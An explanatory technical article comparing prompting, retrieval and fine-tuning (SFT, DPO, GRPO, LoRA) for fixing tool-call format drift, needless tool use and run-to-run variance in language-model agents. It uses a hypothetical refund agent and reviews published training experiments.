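# When fine-tuning beats prompting and retrieval for language-model agents

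## Agents, tool calls and three ways to change how they behave

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model writes an action, usually a request to other software such as a database or a payment system. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model ends the task with an answer. Businesses use agents to search records, send email, manage calendars and deal with customers.

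Developers can change how an agent behaves in three main ways. They can rewrite its instructions, which is prompting. They can have the program find relevant documents during the task and add them to the model's input, which is retrieval. Or they can train the model further on examples of what they want, which is fine-tuning. Practitioners often follow the rule of thumb "fine-tune for behaviour, retrieve for facts". Whether the rule holds for agents depends a good deal on which fault the developers are trying to fix.

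### A refund agent

Suppose an online kitchenware shop has a refund agent with three tools: `get_order` returns an order's record, `check_policy` returns the shop's rule for a kind of item, and `issue_refund` refunds the customer. The example is invented, but it borrows several rules from the retail tasks in *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents.

The model receives one long text. It opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the developers:

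> You handle refunds for a kitchenware shop. Check the policy before you refund anything. Tell the customer what you are about to do and wait for a yes. Make one tool call per message, and put nothing else in that message.

Next come the tool schemas, which describe each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The schema for the third tool might read:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
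  "description": "Refund a delivered order. Use only after check_policy and the customer's consent.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"},
      "method": {"type": "string", "enum": ["original_payment", "gift_card"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "method"],
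    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The customer's message comes last: "The kettle from order W1042 leaks. I want my money back." The shop's website automatically adds the order record to the model's input, which shows that the kettle cost $54, the customer paid by card and the parcel arrived twelve days ago.

In a good episode the model calls `check_policy` and gets back the rule that faulty goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days. It asks the customer to confirm. After the customer agrees, it writes a tool call, which is structured text naming a function and its arguments:

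```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "amount": 54.00, "method": "original_payment"}}
```

The shop's program reads the JSON and makes the payment, since the model runs nothing itself. The program then adds the outcome to the model's input, and the model writes its closing message to the customer.

Schemas are ordinary input text. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's developer guide, the company inserts them into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on and bills them as input tokens. *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's open Qwen models, shows the full template for Qwen3. The schemas go between a pair of tags in the system message, an instruction below them specifies the format of a call, and tool results come back as a special kind of user message. Rewriting a tool's description is therefore a form of prompting.

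Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, write the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, either a tool with its arguments or a final answer. The model, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible action given the history $h_t$ of the task so far and a memory $m_t$, which can hold summaries or retrieved records. The sign $\sim$ means the action is drawn at random from those probabilities. The agent's trajectory is the full record of actions and results.

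### Three faults

In one bad episode, the model first calls `get_order` for W1042, although the record is already in its input. The refund still goes through, but it takes longer and uses more tokens. This is a failure of tool-use discipline, which means calling the right tool when the task needs one, and calling none when the task needs none or no suitable tool exists. Refunding without calling `check_policy` would be a worse failure of the same kind. Whether a call is unnecessary depends on the shop's rules. The retail policy that Yao and colleagues wrote requires the agent to look up the customer's identity by email, or by name and postcode, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. An agent that habitually skips "redundant" lookups would break that rule.

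A second episode goes wrong at the last step. The model writes "Of course! I'm refunding you now:", then the JSON, then "Sorry about the kettle!" The shop's program accepts only messages that contain a call and nothing else, so it can't read this one and issues no refund, even though the customer sees a promise of one. This is called format drift, when the output departs from a required format over a long session or after someone changes the prompt, the template or the model. The same message might have worked elsewhere, since Qwen notes that other text may accompany a call in its template, which uses tags to mark where the call begins and ends.

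Some models produce malformed calls often enough to spoil an experiment. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, left Claude Haiku 3.5, an old model, out of a comparison because more than 15% of its tool-call responses were malformed. Providers now offer a partial fix. OpenAI recommends always switching on strict mode, which uses constrained decoding to block any token that would break the schema. However, when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, strict mode switches off for those calls. Strict mode also doesn't stop an agent from making a well-formed but unnecessary call to `get_order`.

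The third fault is behavioural variance, which means that the agent acts differently across repeated runs or rewordings of one task. When the shop sends the same request twice, the agent refunds $54 to the card in one run, but offers a gift card and closes the case in the other. This happens because each step involves a random draw, and an unlikely choice near the start changes everything the model reads afterwards.

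Some variance is harmless. Two runs can thank the customer in different words and leave identical records in the database. Yao and colleagues judge a run by whether the database matches the correct outcome and whether the customer received any required facts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish consistency of outcome, of path (which actions, in which order) and of resources such as time and money. They count sensitivity to rewording separately, under robustness. Yagubyan found that agents with a stable order of tools were more often correct, while variation in the arguments had no measurable link with success. That second finding may not apply to the shop, because the arguments in those tasks were often search phrases and message texts, where "Alice" and "alice" work equally well. The shop's arguments include refund amounts,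 where a different value can mean paying the customer the wrong sum.

A single score hides the third fault almost completely. For this reason Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. An agent that gets the kettle right in 8 of 10 runs has a pass^1 of 0.8, and a pass^4 of 70/210, or one third.

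### What prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning change

In the notation above, prompting changes the fixed instructions and schemas that the model reads, retrieval changes what goes into $m_t$, and fine-tuning changes $\theta$. In practice, they differ mostly in speed and data.

| | What changes | To alter it | To undo it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions, schemas and worked examples in the input | Edit the text and rerun the tests | Restore the old text | Test cases with known answers, perhaps a few worked examples |
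| Retrieval | Documents or past episodes that the program adds at run time | Edit a document; a new search index takes longer | Remove the document or turn off the search | A maintained collection, and tests of whether the search finds the right item |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Run a new round of training, then all the tests | Go back to the earlier weights | Example outputs, preference pairs or a way to score attempts |

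The quickest way to fix the needless lookup is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to call `get_order` if the order record is already present. Retrieval could also fix it by showing the model an earlier episode in which the agent went straight to the policy. Xu and colleagues describe a system called Memento that retrieves successful past trajectories in this way to guide the current decision. Fine-tuning would train the model on many such episodes and leave the prompt unchanged.

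OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* recommends, as rough starting sizes, a test set of at least 20 questions with answers before trying anything beyond prompting, and at least 50 examples for a first round of fine-tuning. In OpenAI's experience, the quality of the examples matters more than their number, and a common mistake is to train on examples whose format differs slightly from what the model receives in use. If the refund agent will work with retrieved policy documents, its training examples should contain them. Retrieval can fail when the search returns the wrong document or buries the right one among irrelevant ones.

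Fine-tuning covers several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example outputs, such as the correct `check_policy` call in the kettle case.
- Preference optimisation trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred to the other. A pair might set the policy check against the needless lookup. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of attempts at one task, scores each, and makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. A program could score the refund agent by whether the right sum reached the right account.
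- LoRA answers a separate question, namely which numbers the training adjusts. It trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and developers can combine it with any of the other methods. Detaching the matrices restores the old model.

Differences between these methods' loss functions affect what each method can fix, a subject covered by the theory of training objectives. According to Xu and colleagues, SFT needs less computing power and data than reinforcement learning, and methods without training need the least.

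Qwen's *Function Calling* explains that a model can follow the tool protocol either through prompt engineering or through a template it learned in training. Most models that teams now prompt learned such a template when their developers trained them, so a team that only prompts is usually relying on the developer's fine-tuning and deciding whether to add more.

OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, the company closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers can create no new jobs from January 6, 2027. A tuned model runs only until OpenAI retires its base model, and the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano was October 23, 2026. A team that wants to start now has to use another provider or an open-weight model, whose weights it can download. A team can reuse its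 prompts after a model is retired, but it needs to test them again because, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, behaviour changes between model versions.

### The rule of thumb as a hypothesis

An early form of the rule is the title of a post by Kadous and Hakhamaneshi on the blog of the software company Anyscale, *Fine tuning is for form, not facts*. Teaching material from VIPS now recommends training the model for the task and the format, and fetching the facts at run time. OpenAI makes the same distinction more carefully. It advises developers to improve the context when the model's knowledge is missing or outdated, and to work on the model when its format, tone or reasoning is inconsistent. That work can begin with clearer instructions and go on to training.

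OpenAI offers one worked example as evidence, correcting errors in Icelandic sentences. GPT-4 scored 62 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. Three examples in the prompt raised the score to 70, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised it to 87. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model lowered the score by four points. This fits the rule, since the model could already process Icelandic and needed training on the task. But the prompt had only three examples while fine-tuning used 1,000, the models are old, and the task involves no tools, loop or decision about when to act.

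Under this rule, training should be the better fix for the refund agent's needless lookup and for the JSON it wraps in prose. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, it should edit the policy document, because a model that learned the old window in training might keep applying it.

The gift-card case is harder to classify. The model may have had the right policy and applied it inconsistently, which is a behaviour problem. Or the policy document may have covered only unopened kettles, so the model had to guess and guessed differently each time. In that case the cause is a missing fact, which training for consistency would not supply. Yagubyan found much lower agreement between arguments on ambiguous requests than on clear ones (0.52 against 0.72, where 1 means identical), which makes the second explanation plausible. But the study compared different tasks, so it does not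 show that clarifying a request would close the gap.

The rule also leaves out easier options. The developers could remove the `order_id` argument and have the program fill it in, which OpenAI advises whenever the value is already known, and strict mode prevents some format faults. *You probably don’t want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026) argues that fine-tuning takes more engineering than the alternatives and probably costs more, with exceptions for some very high-volume work and for jobs where nobody is waiting for the answer. On that view, most teams should not train even to change behaviour. It would count against the rule if a better prompt or a few retrieved episodes repaired behaviour as well as training did, or if training repaired one fault and introduced another.

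Deciding this takes more than one kind of evidence. Theory can show which outputs a training method makes more probable, but not by how much, or whether the effect carries over to new tools. Training experiments compare the same model before and after training, so they establish that training can repair a fault, but not whether a paragraph of instructions would have done the same. Testing that requires head-to-head comparisons of training and prompting on the same tasks, and the fairness of those comparisons depends on how much effort went into the prompt.

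Repeated runs are the only way to measure variance, but their results can mislead. *GraphACM* (2026) argues that common measures treat two action sequences as wholly different when one contains a single extra step, and proposes comparing the actions an agent takes in equivalent situations. A consistent agent can also be wrong. For example, a training method could cut variance by making the refund agent refuse every claim for a leaking kettle. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs of four models, found 61 combinations of a model and a hard task in which the model behaved consistently, and in 52 of them its answer was wrong.

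Stress tests change the tool names, schemas or wording after training to check whether the agent learned the task or only surface details of its training examples. Cost calculations give the number of requests at which training pays for itself, and they go out of date whenever prices change. Reports from deployed systems cover conditions that laboratory studies rarely include, such as real customers and months of upkeep, and they show how common each method is in practice. These reports seldom have a control group, and teams whose fine-tuning failed have less reason to write about it.

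## What the training objectives predict

Each training method adjusts a model's weights to lower or raise one number, its objective. The formula for that number determines which outputs become more probable, so it helps predict which faults the method will fix in an agent like the kitchenware shop's and which it does not target.

### SFT and the 40 tokens of a tool call

Supervised fine-tuning lowers this loss, given here in the form that Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, use for tool calls:

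$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is everything the model reads before it writes: the system prompt, the schemas, the history and any retrieved text. The example output $y$ has $n$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model with weights $\theta$ gives $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A token the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and one it gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over all examples.

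Every token counts equally in this sum. If an example output is a 40-token tool call, one token near the start, such as the tag that opens a call in Qwen's template, may commit the model to calling a tool. The loss then has one term for whether to make the call and 39 for writing the name, arguments and punctuation. A choice between `get_order` and `check_policy` is made in the tokens of the name, which are still only a few of the 40.

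Suppose that before training, the opening token, which carries the decision, has a probability of 0.5 and each of the 39 other tokens has a probability of 0.9. The opening token then contributes 0.69 to the loss, about 14% of the total, and the others contribute 4.11. Early in training, the model should therefore learn mostly format.

Experiments still have to test this inference from the formula, and the formula also limits how far it holds. Once the model gives each of the 39 tokens a probability of 0.99, together they add only 0.39 to the loss. An opening token still at 0.5 adds 0.69, nearly two thirds of the total. SFT should therefore teach the format first and the decision later, provided that the examples contain a decision to learn. If every example includes a tool call, a model that always makes one has the lowest loss.

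Work on other tasks offers some support. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that the model mainly learned a format. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read playing cards from an image and combine their values, and it got worse at recognizing the cards as SFT continued. They suspect that the frequent reasoning tokens crowded out the rarer tokens that name the cards, but they did not test this.

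The same loss trains the agent to be as consistent or inconsistent as the staff whose work it copies. If every example of a certain request ends in a refund to the card, the loss is lowest when the model gives that outcome a probability of 1. If 30% of the examples end in a gift card instead, the loss is lowest when the model gives the gift card a probability of 0.3 and the refund to the card 0.7.

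### What a preference pair leaves open

The loss for direct preference optimisation compares the preferred output of a pair, $y^+$, with the rejected one, $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each fraction measures how much an output's probability has risen or fallen since then. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Luo and colleagues note that a lower $\beta$ lets the model move further away. As before, training averages over all pairs.

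A preference pair can target a decision more directly than a single example can. Suppose that $y^+$ calls `check_policy` and $y^-$ calls `get_order`. Both begin with the same tokens, whose terms cancel in the subtraction, so the loss depends only on the tool name and what follows it. This suggests that DPO should be better for correcting the needless lookup. But what the model learns depends on the pairs. Luo and colleagues built theirs from questions that Llama 3 8B Instruct answered correctly with access to tools and wrongly without. Such pairs can encourage tool use, but none shows a call that the model should have left out.

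The DPO loss also has a gap. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with three possible outputs and a single preference pair. The paper's outputs are abstract, and the labels below come from the refund agent.

| | Preferred: bare call to `check_policy` | Rejected: needless call to `get_order` | In no pair: `check_policy` call wrapped in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
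| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One optimum under DPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The optimum under SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss contains no term for the third output. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that training has cut the preferred output's probability by a third, to 0.2, and the rejected output's by far more, to 0.001. Because the rejected output has lost a larger share of its probability, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to less than 0.01. The loss approaches zero as the rejected output's probability does, and the remaining 0.8 can go to a message that the shop's program can't read. SFT rules this out because its loss reaches zero only when the preferred output has all the probability.

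The DPO loss doesn't force the bad result, since the SFT optimum also brings that loss to zero, so where the probability goes has to be measured. Yin and colleagues trained three small coding models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) with DPO and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 prompts. The preferred answers lost probability along with the rejected ones, even when SFT had come first, and the freed probability went to whichever output was already most likely. For an agent, that output may or may not be well formed. A team that wants DPO to protect its format should therefore first make the correct format the most likely one, or include pairs in which the rejected output has the format error.

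The gap closes when the preferred and rejected outputs are the only options, because probability taken from one must go to the other. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a very small and old model, to judge whether two questions mean the same. There were only two labels, and each preference pair included both. In single runs, DPO alone reached 89.5% accuracy and SFT reached 89.9%. The three-output case is closer to an agent's situation, because a tool call has many possible variants.

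Yin and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough when a checker can verify the best answer, and that adding DPO after SFT helps when there may be a better answer than the training example. A format is easy to verify, but the right sequence of tools often isn't because, as Luo and colleagues point out, many tools overlap and a task rarely has a single correct trace.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

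GRPO needs no example outputs, since the model learns from its own scored attempts. If attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The mean and the standard deviation (std) cover the rewards of that one group. A positive advantage raises an attempt's probability and a negative one lowers it. To limit each step, the full objective, as Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write it, averages this quantity over the group:

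$$\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,A_i\bigr), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the current probability of attempt $y_i$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than a small amount $\delta$ away from 1.

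Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts at the kettle case. Two go straight to the policy check and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two good attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO can therefore strengthen a behaviour only if the model already shows it sometimes. Chu and colleagues had this problem with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Without a round of SFT first, the model's answers were so unstructured that their program could not extract a reward, and every reinforcement learning run failed.

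Reinforcement learning may do less damage to a model's other abilities than SFT does, because the model trains on its own attempts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and GRPO, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The benchmark scores barely changed as GRPO improved the new skill, but they fell with SFT. In the tool-use task, they fell fastest as the SFT model approached its highest accuracy.

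The best predictor of the loss was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the task's inputs, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a toy image classifier and 71% for the language models.

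The three outputs in the table show why the source of the examples matters. Suppose the shop now accepts prose around a call, so the first and third outputs are correct. Training the model only on its own correct outputs raises their probabilities from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.375 and 0.625. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution over correct outputs is closer to the original, as measured by the reverse KL divergence, KL(new ‖ original). Here that distance is 0.22. SFT on bare calls alone moves all the probability to the first output, which increases the distance to 1.20 without making the answers any more correct.

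An alternative explanation is that GRPO forgets less because it also learns from bad attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task. SFT on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, even though it used no bad attempts. SimPO, a relative of DPO, used wrong answers from another model and behaved like ordinary SFT. This suggests that fixed preference pairs do not protect against forgetting, but the test did not include pairs sampled from the model itself. In the toy task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so the training examples matter more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether these results hold for the largest models.

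### Why errors grow over an episode

SFT on recorded episodes has a further weakness when an agent must take many steps. The examples show what an expert did in situations the expert reached. Once the agent makes a mistake, it reads a history unlike any in its training data, and another mistake becomes more likely.

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

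$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under the trained agent, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the cost under the expert. The episode has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the rate at which the agent departs from the expert in situations that the expert reached. $T$ is squared because a longer episode has more steps at which a first mistake can happen and more steps left to go wrong afterwards.

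Some problems do behave this badly. In one example Ross and colleagues cite, each prediction becomes the input to the next. With a 1% error rate, their formula gives about 0.52 expected mistakes in 10 steps and 1.86 in 20, whereas independent errors would give 0.1 and 0.2.

The growth is much slower if a wrong action is easy to correct and the agent has trained on the situations its own actions lead to. A needless `get_order` adds one call to the refund agent's work, whereas a refund to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Small models are also poor at recovering from errors. According to *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, recovered from more than half of its errors in a multi-turn test of function calling, while Qwen3-8B averaged about 20%.

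Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The trained agent runs the task, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the agent reaches, and the next round of training includes these corrections as well. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that language-model agents do drift further from the expert's situations as an episode goes on. In its version of the remedy, the agent begins an episode and the expert finishes it. The shop could do something similar by training on episodes that open with a needless lookup and then continue correctly.

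How far the bound applies to SFT is a matter of dispute. It rests on counting right and wrong actions, whereas SFT uses the logarithm of the probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that with the logarithmic loss and a deterministic expert, the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward for an episode, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the model could represent, and $n$ the number of expert episodes. The length of the episode does not appear. If the shop scores each case once, as right or wrong, then $R$ is 1 however many steps the case takes. Their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this, and those on text generation mostly did.

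The result assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this assumption the error can again grow with length, and that no objective built from a separate loss for each step avoids the problem entirely. The cases it mentions include a weak model that learns from a strong one and an expert who sees information that the learner does not. Both are common in agent training. A team may train an 8-billion-parameter model on a much larger model's episodes, or use records of staff who consulted a second screen that the model cannot see.

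### Whether SFT memorises

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" (Chu et al.) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) when a task's rules change after training. In a navigation task, models learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. RL raised per-step accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. In a card game with new values for the jack, queen and king, RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, and SFT lowered it to 3.4%. An agent faces a similar change when its tools get new names.

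Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it to the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands up, down, left and right. It solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands as letters or numbers. When the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words, the model solved 93%. It still had the skill but ignored the instructions, which had never varied in training. When each training example used random words for the four commands, success with unseen names rose to between 84% and 92%, but success on ordinary puzzles fell to 91%. Reinforcement learning reached 55% to 76%. Varied names did not help with larger puzzles, which needed training examples with written-out reasoning.

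Other replies cite the length of training and the amount of data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. Its instruction-following score fell after one pass through the data, but after eight passes it was 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training, and coding and science had also improved. Weaker models gained much less, low-quality solutions hurt performance, and resistance to harmful requests declined. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noted that reinforcement learning usually trains on many more samples than SFT. With Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on one answer per question generalised worse than GRPO, but it generalised equally well when both used the same number of answers.

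*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) instead changes the loss to give less weight to samples that the model predicts poorly. This could hurt training on the 40-token call if the poorly predicted token is the one that determines the decision.

These replies refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but several of them rely on reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues got their best result when 90% of the training answers came from a model already trained with GRPO, and Lin and colleagues took their written-out reasoning from another such model. The result with random command names did not rely on reinforcement learning. It is the most useful finding for a team with an agent, because an agent's system prompt and schemas are often identical in every training example.

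### Prompting and retrieval in the same terms

Prompting and retrieval change only $x$, so the model's behaviour on every other input stays the same and neither method can cause forgetting. A prompt line telling the agent not to look up an order it already has can also affect that decision directly, whereas fine-tuning would spread the training signal over 39 other tokens as well. But the line's effect depends on how the existing weights respond to it. If the model tends not to follow it, a better prompt may not be enough, but training can change that tendency.

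Training can also make later prompting less effective. The Sokoban model trained on one fixed prompt no longer responded to changes in the prompt. If a shop trained its agent this way, adding a line to the system prompt might have little effect.

### Predictions for the experiments

1. SFT should repair format with few examples. It should improve the decision to call a tool more slowly, and hardly at all if every training example contains a call. Equal progress on both from the start would count against the 40-token argument.
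2. Preference pairs that differ only in the choice of tool should improve that choice. DPO without earlier SFT should sometimes leave malformed calls as common as before, or make them more common.
3. An agent trained with one fixed set of schemas should do badly when tools or arguments get new names, and varied names in training should prevent most of the loss.
4. The benefit of SFT on expert episodes should shrink as tasks get longer, most of all when a small model copies a large one. Examples of recovery from mistakes should win back part of it.
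5. At equal skill on the new task, training on the model's own successful attempts should cost less general ability than SFT on another model's outputs.
6. Variance between runs should fall only when the training examples agree with one another, or when the reward separates the behaviours that the team wants to tell apart.
7. Where the existing model already responds to instructions about tool choice, a better prompt should do about as well as training. If training still wins by a wide margin against a carefully written prompt, "fine-tune for behaviour" gains support.

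## Training experiments on writing correct tool calls

Researchers at Dialpad, a business communications company, ran a controlled test of which training method best teaches a model to write tool calls. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents*, trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (0.6B to 32B). Each model trained in three ways: SFT with LoRA, GRPO, and SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. They used three public datasets:

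- xLAM has 56,443 training examples. Each is a single request that needs at least one call, and 54% need several calls at once.
- ToolACE has 9,715 examples. In 56% of them the right response is to make no call.
- Glaive has 46,204 examples, mostly from longer conversations. In 73% the right response is to make no call, and none needs several calls at once.

A fourth training set mixed up to 20,000 examples from each.

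Under exact-match scoring, the model writes one reply to a fixed input, and the reply counts only if it reproduces every call in the reference answer, with the right tool and arguments. In the kettle case, a refund to a gift card instead of the original payment method would score zero, and so would unreadable JSON. This makes the test demanding, but the score doesn't show which fault the training fixed.

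### SFT and GRPO on familiar data

Each cell below gives a model's exact-match score (%) before training, after SFT and after GRPO, on new examples from the dataset it trained on.

| Model | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.0 / 85.6 / 79.2 | 19.9 / 26.0 / 20.6 | 42.0 / 44.9 / 45.1 |
| 1.7B | 68.1 / 87.2 / 81.4 | 22.7 / 29.6 / 26.0 | 42.5 / 45.9 / 45.6 |
| 4B | 76.6 / 88.0 / 83.3 | 28.1 / 30.4 / 25.5 | 45.3 / 47.6 / 46.1 |
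| 8B | 75.3 / 87.7 / 84.4 | 27.6 / 31.5 / 30.9 | 43.9 / 47.5 / 46.4 |
| 14B | 77.8 / 89.7 / 85.1 | 29.0 / 32.4 / 30.1 | 46.1 / 47.1 / 47.3 |
| 32B | 78.3 / 88.7 / 85.8 | 28.5 / 32.9 / 28.7 | 44.8 / 46.9 / 47.3 |

SFT beat the untrained model in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, and it was the best of the three methods in 15. In the other three, all on Glaive, it trailed the best method by 1.2 points or less.

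On xLAM, the gain from SFT falls from 19.6 points for the 0.6B model to 10.4 points for the 32B model, because the larger models score higher before training. After SFT, all six models score between 85% and 90%. The smallest model with SFT scores seven points higher than the largest without it.

The other two datasets show much smaller gains, from 2.3 to 6.9 points on ToolACE and from 1.0 to 3.6 on Glaive. Each test set has 1,000 examples, so chance can move a score near 45% by about three points either way. A single Glaive gain is therefore weak evidence, although all six Glaive scores rose.

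The low scores on these two datasets are also puzzling. If the test examples resemble the training examples and correctly making no call counts as a match, a model that never called a tool should score about 56% on ToolACE and 73% on Glaive. No model came close to either figure. Scoring every response without a call as a failure could explain the ToolACE scores but not the Glaive scores, which reach 48% even though only 27% of the examples contain a call. Laskar and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. The xLAM results are easier to trust because every xLAM example needs a call.

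The untrained models used the same short, standard prompt for all three datasets. It listed the tools, gave the format for a call and told the model to answer directly if no tool applied, but it had no worked examples. Some of the gain on xLAM may come from learning that dataset's conventions, such as when to fill in an optional argument, and a few examples in the prompt might have taught the model some of those too.

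All of these SFT results used LoRA. At 4B, Laskar and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model. It scored lower than LoRA on all three datasets, with 80.4% against 88.0% on xLAM, 22.8% against 30.4% on ToolACE and 44.1% against 47.6% on Glaive. On ToolACE and Glaive, it also did worse than no training. They suggest that LoRA better preserves the model's existing tool-use ability. That is plausible, but they compared the methods at only one model size, with one learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for each. A poorly chosen rate for full fine-tuning could produce the same result.

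### When requests differ from the training data

Laskar and colleagues also tested each model on the datasets it had not trained on. After SFT on Glaive, the six models averaged 64.8% on xLAM, down from 73.7% before training. The small models declined most, with the 1.7B model falling from 68.1% to 43.5%. The 32B model improved slightly, from 78.3% to 80.5%.

A likely reason is that no Glaive example contains several calls at once, while more than half of the xLAM requests need several. If the kitchenware shop trained a small model on chats with at most one call each, its agent might stop handling requests that involve two orders.

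GRPO on the same Glaive data did not cause this damage. The GRPO models averaged 76.5% on xLAM, and all six beat their untrained versions. On Glaive, they scored within 1.5 points of the SFT models. This supports the prediction that training on a model's own attempts reduces general ability less than SFT does when both reach equal skill on the new task.

ToolACE gave the opposite result. Models trained on it with SFT averaged 75.3% on xLAM, and those trained with GRPO averaged 62.6%. The GRPO average is low because three models collapsed. The 4B model, for example, dropped from 76.6% to 41.4%, and the 32B model from 78.3% to 57.0%, but the 8B and 14B models improved a little. Model size doesn't explain this pattern, but a few unstable training runs might, since there is only one score per setting.

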